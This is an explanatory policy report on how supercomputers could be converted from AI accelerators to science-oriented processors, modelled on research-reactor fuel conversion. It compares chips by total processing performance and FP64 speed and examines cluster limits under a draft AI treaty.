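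Training an AI model involves multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers. In a simple neural-network layer, one matrix holds the weights and the other holds the incoming data, according to Nvidia's guide to deep-learning performance. NHR PerfLab's *Why Matrix Processing* (2025), a German seminar on high-performance computing, calls this operation the "architect's dream". Multiplying two matrices with N rows and N columns takes about 2N³ operations, but the chip moves only about 4N² numbers to and from memory. With N at 1,000, that is 500 operations for every number moved, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast the multiplication runs. Chipmakers have therefore added matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia and AMD GPUs have them, as do some Intel and IBM server processors.

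When a chip multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, it does only about two operations per number loaded, so its arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. Many simulations behave this way. A weather model, for example, works out each grid box's new temperature from a few neighbouring values. The speed of such a program depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory. Trained AI models are limited in the same way when they write text, because they produce it one small piece at a time.

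Large simulations and large training runs also need links between chips. If each chip in a weather model handles a block of 100 × 100 × 100 boxes, it exchanges only the outer layer, about 6 per cent of the boxes, with its neighbours at each step. Simulations that use Fourier transforms exchange much more, because every chip needs data from every other. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their proposed changes to the model after each step. For a model with 10 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, the changes amount to 20 gigabytes, which take 6.4 seconds to send over a 25-gigabit link, the threshold in MIRI's draft agreement, but about a tenth of a second over the 1.6-terabit links that connect racks of Nvidia's latest chips. The blogger chuanli11 (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, expected those racks to run most workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the previous generation, depending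 on whether arithmetic or communication limits the speed.

Scientific computing mainly needs fast FP64 arithmetic, while AI mainly needs fast matrix arithmetic in short number formats. Both use memory bandwidth and links between chips. A limit that targets AI without hurting science therefore has to apply to the short formats and the matrix units, which account for most of a chip's total processing performance (TPP).

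### How export rules measure a chip

The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It gives TPP, the product of speed and bit length, as a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can do each second. The formula contains a 2 because each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition. If a chip supports several number formats, the formula uses the one that gives the highest product.

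The formula excludes sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some calculations involving zeros, but chipmakers often include its effect in the speeds they publish. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FP16 operations a second, and a footnote in its data sheet gives the rate without sparsity as half that. Putting the listed figure into the formula would produce a TPP twice the official one.

American officials have previously changed which arithmetic they count when controlling computer exports. Until 2006 they used composite theoretical performance, which gave credit for operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that officials from four departments found that this measure gave cheap systems built from ordinary microprocessors similar ratings to specialised vector computers, which mattered more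 for national security. They replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which counts 64-bit operations and gives extra weight to vector processors.

In 2006, therefore, the computers considered dangerous were those good at simulation, and for some purposes that is still true. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies controls on advanced chips by their use in exascale supercomputing as well as in AI, and mentions weapons of mass destruction. Converted computers would be less useful for training AI but just as useful for simulating weapons.

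Later rules add memory bandwidth as a second measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply for case-by-case review of sales to China if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters must also report the chip's link speed, memory capacity and peak power use, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample. A conversion programme could use similar tests to check processors, much as a laboratory checks the enrichment of fuel.

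### Seven processors compared

The table gives peak rates without sparsity, in trillions of operations a second (TFLOPS). The H100 figures come from Nvidia and from Lockwood, whose website documents supercomputer hardware. The figures for Rubin, Nvidia's current generation, come from Nvidia. Those for the MI300A, which combines a GPU and a general-purpose processor and powers the El Capitan supercomputer in California, come from AMD (2025). Those for the MI355X, an AMD chip aimed at AI, also come from Lockwood. The figures for the MI430X, which AMD designed for science and expects to sell from 2027, are projections. The last two rows are calculated from each processor's number of cores, clock speed and operations per cycle. They cover Fujitsu's A64FX, which runs the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, and the Xeon 8480+, an Intel server processor with matrix units.

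| Processor | FP64, ordinary units | FP64, matrix units | FP16 | FP8 or 8-bit integer | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | 67 | 990 | 1,979 | 15,840 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | – | 4,000 | 17,500 | 140,000 | 19.2 |
| AMD MI300A | 61 | 123 | 981 | 1,961 | 15,690 | 5.3 |
| AMD MI355X | 79 | 79 | 2,517 | 5,033 | 40,270 | 8 |
| AMD MI430X | 288 | – | – | – | about 36,800 | 23.3 |
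| Fujitsu A64FX | 3.4 | – | 13.5 | 27 | 216 | 1.0 |
| Intel Xeon 8480+ | 3.6 | – | 115 | 229 | 1,835 | 0.3 |

The MI430X's TPP is calculated from its projected 4-bit rate of 9,200 TFLOPS. If AMD included sparsity in that rate, the TPP would be about 18,400.

Nvidia's latest chip, Rubin, is no faster than the H100 on ordinary FP64 arithmetic, although the H100 had tripled the FP64 speed of the previous generation's matrix units. Scientists who buy Rubin instead of the H100 get almost nine times the 8-bit speed, which adds AI capacity, and nearly six times the memory bandwidth.

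AMD also reduced FP64 performance, then partly reversed course. The matrix units of its MI300X could do 163 trillion FP64 operations a second, according to AMD's description of that generation, and the MI355X that followed manages less than half of that. heise online covered the change under the title *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X*. For the later MI430X, AMD (2026) projected more than 200 TFLOPS of FP64 in May 2026 and had raised the figure to 288 by July. Its sister chip for AI, the MI455X, has the same memory bandwidth but does 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to AMD, for a TPP of 160,000. The two chips show that a maker can build a scientific version of an AI chip with less than a quarter of the AI chip's TPP.

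### How far conversion could cut TPP

If a chip can do F trillion FP64 operations per second, its TPP is at least 64 × F, because FP64 counts towards TPP and its numbers are 64 bits long. No redesign can lower the TPP below that without slowing the chip's FP64 arithmetic.

The floor for an H100 is a TPP of 64 × 34 = 2,176, or 64 × 67 = 4,288 for programs that can use its matrix units. Its actual TPP is 15,840, so replacing it with a chip that has the same FP64 speed and no surplus AI capacity would cut TPP by a factor of 3.7 to 7.3. For programs that solve large sets of linear equations, measured results are near the lower end of that range. Lockwood finds that H100 supercomputers reach 55 to 59 TFLOPS per chip on the benchmark that ranks the world's fastest machines, which means a factor of about 4.2 to 4.5.

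| Processor | Floor (64 × F) | Actual TPP | Largest possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, ordinary units | 2,176 | 15,840 | 7.3 times |
| H100, matrix units | 4,288 | 15,840 | 3.7 times |
| Rubin | 2,112 | 140,000 | 66 times |
| MI300A, ordinary units | 3,923 | 15,690 | 4 times |
| MI300A, matrix units | 7,846 | 15,690 | 2 times |
| MI355X | 5,030 | 40,270 | 8 times |
| MI430X | 18,432 | about 36,800 | 2 times |
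| A64FX | 216 | 216 | none |
| Xeon 8480+ | 229 | 1,835 | 8 times |

An H100 with its matrix units permanently switched off would have almost exactly the lowest TPP that its FP64 speed permits. In Lockwood's figures, its ordinary units do 33.5 trillion operations a second in FP64, 66.9 in FP32 and 133.8 in FP16, and each rate multiplied by its bit length comes to about 2,140. Rubin's ordinary units are geared more towards AI, since they run FP32 at four times the FP64 rate instead of twice. Switching off its matrix units would leave a TPP of at least 4,160, double the minimum for its FP64 speed.

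The ratio of TPP to FP64, in the last column of the table, is the closest thing a chip has to enrichment. Adding more uranium at 19.75 per cent does not change its enrichment, and adding more A64FX chips does not change their ratio. TPP is more like a quantity of uranium, because two chips have twice the TPP of one. The MI430X is a much better scientific chip than the H100 by the ratio, but a strict limit on each chip's TPP would ban it first, because even the floor for its TPP, 18,432, is higher than the H100's TPP.

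The American rule of 2026 would work badly as a conversion standard. The H100 and the MI300A fall below both of its thresholds. The MI430X exceeds the bandwidth threshold and probably the TPP threshold too, although it has more than eight times the FP64 speed of an H100 for about 2.3 times the TPP. This isn't a flaw in the rule, which is meant to limit what Chinese buyers can do with AI, but a limit for scientific computers would need to consider the ratio of FP64 speed to TPP as well as a threshold.

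TPP can also understate what conversion achieves. It counts one 32-bit operation the same as four 8-bit operations, but a developer training a model would much rather have the four. Suppose a converted chip kept the H100's FP64 and FP32 speeds and dropped every shorter format. Its TPP would still be about 2,140, but it could do at most 67 trillion operations a second in any format, about 30 times fewer than the H100's 1,979 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic. A good limit might therefore cover both TPP and the number of operations a second a chip can do in its fastest format.

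A neural network can still learn with 64-bit numbers, though more slowly than with shorter ones, so any processor that can run a simulation can train a model to some extent. Processors therefore have no equivalent of uranium's 6 per cent enrichment cut-off, at or below which the bare metal cannot sustain a chain reaction in any amount.

### Programs that wait for memory

FP64 speed is a poor guide to performance when a program spends its time waiting for data. An H100 can read about 0.42 trillion FP64 numbers a second from memory, and its ordinary units can do 34 trillion FP64 operations a second. A program must do 81 operations on each number it loads to keep those units busy. If it does only two, the H100 cannot exceed 0.84 TFLOPS, or 2.5 per cent of its peak.

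Such a program would lose nothing on a chip with the same memory and a fortieth of the arithmetic, and the possible cut in TPP is correspondingly larger. For a program that does k operations per number loaded, the H100 can use only 0.42 × k TFLOPS, so the floor is about 27 × k and the cut about 590 / k:

- k = 2: about 300 times
- k = 10: about 60 times
- k = 81: 7.3 times, the same as before

The A64FX is an existing chip with something like this design. Between three and four of them match the memory bandwidth of one H100, with a combined TPP of about 700, roughly 1/22 of the H100's. They would be much slower than the H100 at multiplying large FP64 matrices, and their memory is slow by 2026 standards.

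The same calculation reduces the MI430X's advantage. Its FP64 rate is almost nine times Rubin's, but a program limited by memory speed would run only about a fifth faster on it, because its memory is only that much faster. Scientists with such programs have no reason to want its 288 TFLOPS. A chip with fast memory and a low arithmetic rate would serve them better, and it would also be the safest to give them.

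A limit on memory bandwidth, like the one in the 2026 export rule, would therefore affect the simulations that could most easily do without AI hardware. But officials have reason to restrict bandwidth, because it helps chips run finished AI models. It also helps with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, because much of the time goes to generating text. A scientific chip with fast memory would be poor at the main training of a large model but better at this later stage, and TPP would not reflect the difference.

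### Chips that fake 64-bit arithmetic

Nvidia has already produced the opposite of a converted chip. The H800, a version of the H100 for Chinese customers, runs FP64 at about 1 TFLOPS instead of 34 but keeps the full FP16 speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Losing nearly all of its FP64 speed did not change the chip's TPP, so TPP does not show that the chip has become useless for a large class of simulations. The ratio does, because at 1 TFLOPS the floor is 64, about 1/250 of the H800's TPP.

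A chip with weak FP64 hardware can still produce 64-bit results through emulation. Software splits each long number into several short pieces, multiplies each piece of one number by each piece of the other on the fast matrix units, and adds up the partial products. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* reproduces an Nvidia table that lists Rubin at 33 TFLOPS for ordinary FP64 and 200 TFLOPS for FP64 matrix multiplication. The higher figure relies on emulation.

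Emulating FP64 gives some scientists fast arithmetic on AI chips, but it makes conversion harder. Rubin needs a TPP of 140,000 to deliver 200 emulated TFLOPS, or 700 per TFLOPS, while real FP64 hardware needs as little as 64. Rubin could do about 88 operations in 8-bit arithmetic in the time it takes to do one emulated operation. A limit that removed Rubin's matrix units would also remove its emulated FP64.

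Chipmakers and scientists still disagree about how much real FP64 hardware science needs. AMD (2026) announced a panel on the question at a computing conference in Texas and argued that accurate simulations will supply training data for future AI models. Intersect360 Research's *Precision at Scale*, which AMD distributes, calls the role of double precision in science essential and unchanged. AMD has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the chips with the most FP64. heise online's *Back to basics* describes FP64 as necessary for accurate physical simulations.

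Conversion would become easier if more programs moved to 32-bit numbers. A program that now does 34 trillion FP64 operations a second on an H100 could do as many FP32 operations a second on a chip with a TPP of 1,088. That is half the earlier floor, and the H100's TPP is almost 15 times as high.

### Many permitted chips make one forbidden machine

A limit on each chip does little to stop a buyer who can afford more chips. Between seven and eight H100s with their matrix units switched off have the same TPP as one normal H100. Large stocks of HALEU pose a similar problem under the 20 per cent rule, but a chip buyer doesn't need a critical mass before the purchase becomes useful.

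Fugaku has 158,976 A64FX processors. Each has a TPP of 216, far below any threshold that governments have proposed. Together they have the TPP of about 2,170 H100s, slightly more than the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. Their real training speed is much lower because they do not handle short number formats nearly as well. Even so, in May 2024 Fujitsu, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and several Japanese partners announced Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 380 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They used 13,824 of Fugaku's processors and had to rewrite its matrix multiplication software, making it about six times faster.

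That run, on a supercomputer with no AI accelerators, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This is tiny compared with a frontier model's training run, but it exceeds the 10^22 threshold above which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval.

Size matters more than chip design in the largest machines. The next table gives estimates of how long a computer that can do 10^18 FP64 operations a second, roughly the class of Frontier at Oak Ridge, would need to reach MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP. The estimates follow MIRI's method in assuming that the chips run at half their peak speed.

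| Chips in the computer | Fastest format used | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 8-bit | about 1 hour |
| H100 | 8-bit | 9.4 hours |
| Chips at the TPP floor | 8-bit | 2.9 days |
| Chips with only FP64 and FP32 | FP32 | 11.6 days |

Conversion would make a banned training run take days instead of hours. That could give inspectors time to notice, but the run would still be possible. The estimates for the converted machines also overstate how well weak chips work together, so the real delay would be longer.

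Rule-makers therefore have to count clusters as well as chips. The simplest method is already in the export regulations, which, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, instruct exporters to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of every chip in a shipment. Some countries have also had a national TPP allocation. The 2026 rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number that its maker sells in the United States. MIRI's draft also sums TPP over chips, and its limit of 16 H100-equivalents comes to 253,440 TPP.

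Under that limit, a laboratory's choice of chip would greatly affect how much FP64 performance it could have without monitoring. One Rubin chip would provide 33 TFLOPS, sixteen H100s 544, and six MI430Xs 1,728. With chips at the floor, such as the A64FX, the laboratory could have about 3,960. Conversion would therefore help the owners of small and medium-sized clusters most, because they could do much more simulation below the monitoring threshold. A machine in Frontier's class would be about 250 times over the limit even with chips at the floor.

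A limit on clusters must define what counts as a cluster. Adding up the chips' TPP assumes that they work together perfectly, which they don't. Slower links make chips spend more time waiting for each other's results, and MIRI's 25-gigabit threshold relies on this delay. Fast links can help compensate for weak chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses fast optical links to join 384 Ascend processors, each much slower than Nvidia's best, and the treaty text lists it as a covered cluster alongside Nvidia's racks.

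Researchers have also found ways to train over poor network links. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the combined model. On small language models, eight sites that communicated 500 times less often matched ordinary training. At that rate, the average communication time per step for a 10-billion-parameter model on a 25-gigabit link would fall from 6.4 seconds to about a hundredth of a second.

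The American start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model of that size, over the internet. Up to 14 servers on three continents took part at once, and their chips were busy about 83 per cent of the time. Each server held eight H100s, half of MIRI's cluster limit. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 took, so it does not show that the method works for frontier models.

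MIRI's definition would still cover such a run, because it treats chips that work on one task as a cluster wherever they are. But inspectors would have to discover that the sites were cooperating, and the traffic between them could be very light.

Memory is a harder obstacle to overcome, because DiLoCo requires every site to hold a full copy of the model. Training commonly takes a dozen or more bytes of memory per parameter, so sixteen H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes in total, can train a model of about 100 billion parameters. Six MI430Xs would stay under the TPP limit and hold 2,592 gigabytes, which is why the memory limit in MIRI's paper matters. A chip that is better for science could therefore also let each hidden site train a model twice as large.

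## Processors that could replace AI accelerators in science

A laboratory can convert a supercomputer only if a suitable processor exists. Reactor operators waited years for silicide fuel, and some are still waiting for uranium-molybdenum fuel. Computing centres are better placed, because processors with fast FP64 arithmetic and modest AI capacity already run large simulations. A machine that uses such processors has led the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers since June 2026.

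### LineShine, a supercomputer without GPUs

LineShine is a supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, China. It runs on 45,360 LX2 processors, general-purpose chips whose 304 cores each have their own vector and matrix units. Each LX2 also has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI accelerators use, and reads it slightly faster than an H100 reads its own. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the chip's peak speed as 60.3 TFLOPS in FP64 and 241.2 in FP16. In 8-bit arithmetic it does about 960 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 7,680. The LX2 therefore has half the TPP of an H100 but about 90 per cent of the FP64 speed of the H100's matrix units.

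The TOP500 ranks machines by the Linpack benchmark, a large dense set of linear equations. According to TOP500, LineShine, which has no GPUs, solved it at 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10^18 FP64 operations a second) while drawing 42.2 megawatts. The runner-up, El Capitan, uses AMD's MI300A. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts LineShine's power draw about 42 per cent higher than El Capitan's, for 21.5 per cent more speed, so each operation takes about a sixth more energy. Dongarra lists a higher power figure for El Capitan, 36 megawatts, which would make the two machines about equally efficient. On either figure, doing without GPUs adds little to energy use on this benchmark.

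Linpack is close to a best case for matrix units. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tests a more typical program, SPECFEM3D, which seismologists use to simulate earthquake waves. The program divides the ground into blocks and describes the wave inside each block with a polynomial. A polynomial of higher order follows the wave more closely, so the blocks can be larger. The paper compares two LX2s with two Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. At order 4, a common setting, the A100s were about twice as fast, and at order 7 the two pairs were about equally fast. This is a modest result for the LX2, whose peak FP64 speed is about six times that of an A100.

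The matrix units made the whole program 5 per cent faster at order 4 and 26 per cent faster at order 7. Seismologists who kept their present settings would lose little if a regulator had the units removed. But order 7 reached the same accuracy as order 4 in about a quarter of the time, mostly because it needs fewer grid points. Matrix units help more as the order rises, so scientists who redesign their programs may come to rely on the hardware that conversion would remove.

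LineShine can also train AI models. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, used it to train models that predict the forces between atoms. A version with 11.5 billion parameters trained at 1.2 exaflops in FP32, 24 per cent of the machine's peak. A Chinese GPU supercomputer reached 1.0 exaflops on the same version. The researchers ran the larger version only long enough to measure its speed, and fully trained only a smaller one with 1.09 billion parameters. At 1.2 exaflops, LineShine would take less than ten days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft agreement bans a training run.

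The comparison with the GPU machine favors LineShine because models of atomic forces need FP32. In FP16, which suits language models, the GPU machine's peak is about twice LineShine's. LineShine also ranked only fourth, at 7.92 exaflops, on a separate benchmark that lets machines do most of the Linpack work in low precision. TOP500 attributes the modest gain over its ordinary score to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. Experts told Reuters, in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), that LineShine's TOP500 rank is better evidence of China's self-sufficiency than of its standing in AI.

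The Shenzhen centre designed the LX2 with Huawei, according to *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026). Outside China, Intel has also sold a server processor with HBM, the Xeon Max. But LineShine is the strongest evidence that a laboratory can have a leading supercomputer without GPUs.

### Fugaku, and the GPUs in its successor

Japan's Fugaku has used processors with HBM since 2020. Its A64FX chips have no matrix units and get most of their speed from vector units, as heise online's *Fugaku Next* explains. Vector units apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Japan's Earth Simulator used this approach in 2002 with dedicated vector processors.

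Fugaku is much slower than newer machines on Linpack, but it compares far better with them on the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG). HPCG solves equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero, as in many physical simulations, so the result depends mainly on how fast a machine can fetch data. The HPCG scores below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), and the power figures come from TOP500, Dongarra and Tom's Hardware. The TPP rows are calculated from the chips' peak speeds.

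| | LineShine | El Capitan | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 45,360 LX2 | about 46,000 MI300A | 158,976 A64FX |
| Peak FP64 (exaflops) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| HPCG (petaflops) | 22.00 | 17.41 | 16.00 |
| Power (MW) | 42 | 30 to 36 | 28 |
| HPCG per megawatt (petaflops) | 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Total TPP, in H100-equivalents | about 22,000 | about 45,000 | about 2,170 |
| HPCG per H100-equivalent (TFLOPS) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 7.4 |

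Fugaku achieves 92 per cent of El Capitan's HPCG score with a fifth of its peak FP64 speed and about a twentieth of its TPP. It uses about as much energy for this work as machines several years newer, although the comparison is rough because the power figures don't come from HPCG runs. For programs limited by memory access, a machine like Fugaku is close to what a conversion programme would aim for, although it can still train a modest language model such as Fugaku-LLM.

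Japan is nevertheless moving away from this design. RIKEN (2025), the research institute that runs Fugaku, announced that Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, would combine a new Fujitsu processor called MONAKA-X with Nvidia GPUs. RIKEN is aiming for more than five times Fugaku's hardware performance. According to Tom's Hardware, FugakuNEXT would be the first Japanese flagship supercomputer to use GPUs, should start work around 2030, and has a development budget of more than 110 billion yen (about $740 million).

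In the design that Lockwood documents, the GPUs supply 800 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth and the Fujitsu processors just over 7. Fugaku's processors supply about 160, so if a treaty made RIKEN remove the GPUs, its scientists would have about a twentieth of the memory bandwidth they have today. The Fujitsu processor will have matrix units too, and possibly a separate unit for neural networks.

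### A new chip for FP64

The Israeli start-up NextSilicon designed its Maverick-2 chip around 64-bit simulations, and American nuclear weapons laboratories are testing it. According to a report from The Register, which SoylentNews reposted, the laboratories are interested because chipmakers have shifted towards AI arithmetic.

In an ordinary processor, instructions fetch numbers from memory, work on them and put them back. Maverick-2 instead has a grid of small arithmetic units that software sets up for each program, and each result passes straight to the next unit, which saves a lot of data movement. NextSilicon claims 600 GFLOPS on HPCG at 750 watts in *Maverick-2 Powers HPC & AI At Half The Power*. Dividing LineShine's score by its number of processors gives 485 GFLOPS for an LX2, which draws 690 watts. The two chips are close, though the comparison favours Maverick-2 because a single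 chip doesn't have to wait for thousands of others.

NextSilicon has delivered few chips so far. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico has 128 of them in a test system called Spectra. NextSilicon announced in *Spectra Supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories Achieves Full System Acceptance* (2026) that the system met all of Sandia's acceptance requirements in May 2026. Los Alamos received four more chips in November and will run its own simulation codes on them, according to Business News This Week's *NextSilicon Delivers the Maverick-2 Accelerator to Advance Reconfigurable Computing*.

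It is unclear how well Maverick-2 could train a large model. NextSilicon has not published the chip's peak speed (ServerNews, *LANL испытает ускорители Maverick-2*, 2026), so nobody outside the company can calculate its TPP. Its design would not prevent AI use, because Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova have all built AI chips on the same principle. A regulator would have to test the chip before approving it as a substitute.

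AMD's MI430X is more conventional, but its TPP is well above an H100's. Both companies serve a scientific market that is tiny compared with the AI market. If AMD decided that scientists bought too few chips to justify a separate product, a conversion programme would lose one of its few suppliers. American reactor conversion depends on BWXT in a similar way.

### Machines for one problem

D. E. Shaw Research, an American company, builds supercomputers that run almost nothing except molecular dynamics, a kind of simulation that follows the atoms of a protein or a drug as they push and pull on each other. Each step covers a few millionths of a billionth of a second, so tracking a slow change in a protein's shape can take billions of steps. The company's Anton 3 chip has 528 units that calculate the forces between pairs of atoms and 528 small processors, according to Jani (2021), in *Anton 3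 Cracks Molecular Dynamics*.

*Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reported that 512 Anton 3 chips could simulate 100 microseconds of the motion of a million atoms per day. It put this speed at more than 100 times that of any other supercomputer then available, with about a tenth of the energy use per simulated microsecond. The claim is five years old and comes from the machine's builders, but GPUs would have needed very large gains to close the gap.

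Anton 3 is probably the safest candidate. Its force units would be of little use for multiplying a neural network's matrices, so only its small processors could do much of that work. It is also too specialized to run a weather model at a useful speed, and building a different machine for each branch of science would require many design teams. According to The Next Platform, D. E. Shaw Research had just under 40 people designing, building and programming Anton 3, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made the chips. Outsiders could rent time on the two earlier generations or buy a system.

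Specialised hardware may become unsuitable even for molecular dynamics. Zhou and colleagues trained their model because neural networks can predict atomic forces nearly as accurately as quantum calculations, using a small fraction of the computation. A chip that calculates forces from fixed formulas cannot easily switch to that method.

### Moving the software

Scientists would also have to adapt their programs, because a program written for one kind of processor often runs slowly on another, or not at all. The largest effort of this kind was the US Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project, which spent about $1.8 billion over roughly seven years. Its teams adapted about two dozen simulation programs, along with dozens of shared software packages, to GPU machines such as Frontier. Several programs ended up more than 50 times faster than on the leading machines of 2016, though much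 of that gain came from the bigger hardware. Adapting each program cost less than about $75 million on average, since the $1.8 billion also paid for the shared packages and for chipmakers' research.

A second move should take less work, because many teams now write their programs with a portability layer, which is software that translates one set of instructions for several kinds of chip. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) describes one such program, which simulates the force that binds quarks together. The program uses a layer called Kokkos and runs on an Intel processor, an older Huawei one and the LX2. But it doesn't yet use the LX2's matrix units, which supply about three-quarters of the chip's peak speed. With Kokkos, the physicists don't have to rewrite the program for a new chip, but they still have to tune it to get the most from the chip.

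Tuning software for these processors can greatly increase its speed. SPECFEM3D ran on the LX2 without tuning, but Wang and colleagues made it four to six times faster by reorganising its calculations and sharing memory between cores. Zhou and colleagues got a four- to fivefold speedup on LineShine after writing their own software to move data in and out of its small HBM. Skipping this work could slow a laboratory's code more than choosing a chip with a quarter of the arithmetic speed.

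NextSilicon leaves the program unchanged. Its compiler first runs the program on an ordinary processor, records which calculations depend on which, and then arranges them on the chip. Sandia Lab News (2026) estimates that this could save researchers months to years of work. Sandia has confirmed that the HPCG benchmark and two simulation programs, LAMMPS and SPARTA, would run from the first day, but it still has to find out how many others will. Reactor engineers similarly kept the shape of the fuel plates when they changed the fuel.

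Developing a reactor fuel also takes years, but engineers had to qualify silicide fuel only once for reactors in many countries. Each operator then needed a safety analysis for its own reactor but didn't have to develop its own fuel. The equivalent in computing is a program that many laboratories share, such as LAMMPS. Once somebody has tuned it for a new chip, every user can copy the tuned version for free, which isn't possible with reactor fuel.

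The software cost is larger for programs that only one group uses, and it recurs. Silicide fuel has served reactors for decades, whereas a computing centre typically replaces its machine after five or six years. A conversion programme would therefore have to keep its chips compatible from one generation to the next, or keep paying for software.

### Fast FP64 arithmetic and nuclear weapons

Conversion would steer scientists towards FP64 computing, which weapons designers also use to calculate how a nuclear device implodes and how its chain reaction spreads. Morgan thinks China builds its large processor-only machines to design weapons as well as to advance science. In the United States, NNSA runs the reactor conversion programme and oversees the weapons laboratories that are testing Maverick-2.

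Adjusted peak performance, the American export measure of 2006, is the sum of a computer's processor speeds in trillions of 64-bit operations a second, each multiplied by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other. Controls initially applied to computers above 0.75. The next table applies the formula to a computer with a single modern chip, using 0.3 throughout.

| Chip | Adjusted peak performance | TPP |
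|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 0.3 | 15,840 |
| Fujitsu A64FX | 1.0 | 216 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 10 | 140,000 |
| LX2 | 18 | 7,680 |
| AMD MI430X | 86 | about 36,800 |

The 2006 threshold would block the A64FX but allow the H800, which was used to train DeepSeek-V3, while a limit based on TPP would do the opposite.

FP64 performance is still a concern. Since October 2022, American rules have restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, which they define as machines with at least 100 petaflops in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. Reaching the FP64 threshold would take about 3,000 Rubin chips, but only about 350 MI430Xs. If chipmakers responded to a cap on AI by selling more chips like the MI430X, assembling a machine for weapons simulation would become easier.

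Reactor conversion involved a similar trade-off between uranium and plutonium, but Glaser could look for the best compromise because he measured both dangers in critical masses. Nobody has a common unit for the dangers of weapons simulations and large AI models, so governments would have to judge between them.

The added risk is probably small. Conversion itself does not change a machine's FP64 speed, so a laboratory that converts gains no new ability to simulate weapons. Under MIRI's cluster limit, even chips at the TPP floor would give an unmonitored laboratory only about 4 petaflops, a twenty-fifth of the supercomputer rule's FP64 threshold. Inspectors would monitor any larger cluster.

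Basic weapons design also needs much less computing than these thresholds suggest. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. The fastest machine on the first TOP500 list, published nine months later, reached about 60 GFLOPS on Linpack. A single A64FX has a peak speed more than 50 times that, so a government that wants to design a simple bomb can already get enough computing power. Large simulations matter more to countries that want advanced warheads without testing them, and most of those already have supercomputers.

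The controls have a mixed record. The United States barred several Chinese supercomputing centres from buying American-designed chips. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, argues that this forced China to develop its own supply chain, which he considers at least as good as anyone else's in many ways. LineShine's components are all Chinese-designed, and many appear to have been made in China. A government that tried to limit the FP64 risk of conversion by refusing to export the substitute chips might get the same result.

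## How much science conversion kept, and would keep

A fast substitute processor is useful to a laboratory only if its scientists can finish about as much work as before at about the same cost. Reactor operators had the same worry about low-enriched fuel. The National Academies say that reactors had to maintain their performance for conversion to win the support of operators and users, so the conversion programme needed a test of how much performance a reactor could acceptably lose.

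### The test for reactors

Experts in the international fuel-cycle evaluation of 1980 set the first criteria for conversion. They agreed that safety margins and fuel reliability should not fall below those of the HEU design, and that any loss of performance, such as flux per unit of power, or rise in operating costs should be no more than "marginal". They did not put a number on "marginal".

The American programme required a fuel assembly to be qualified through irradiation tests, commercially available, and suitable for the particular reactor. A suitable fuel lasts about as long as the old one, so the operator uses no more assemblies a year. It also meets the reactor's safety criteria and keeps technical and economic performance close enough to the old level for the reactor to continue its mission.

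Fuel life affects research as well as cost, because a reactor that needs refuelling more often spends more of the year shut down. Suitability also depends on the size and shape of the core, because the experiments around it are in fixed positions.

The conversion programme typically accepted a new core if its reactivity was within 10 per cent of the old core's, the reactor needed no major modifications and operating costs did not rise significantly. These criteria come from *NRAD HEU to LEU Conversion* (2024), a presentation about a small reactor in Idaho that makes neutron images. Reactivity describes how far a core is from the point where it can just sustain a chain reaction. A core needs some excess reactivity to keep running as it heats up and its fuel burns.

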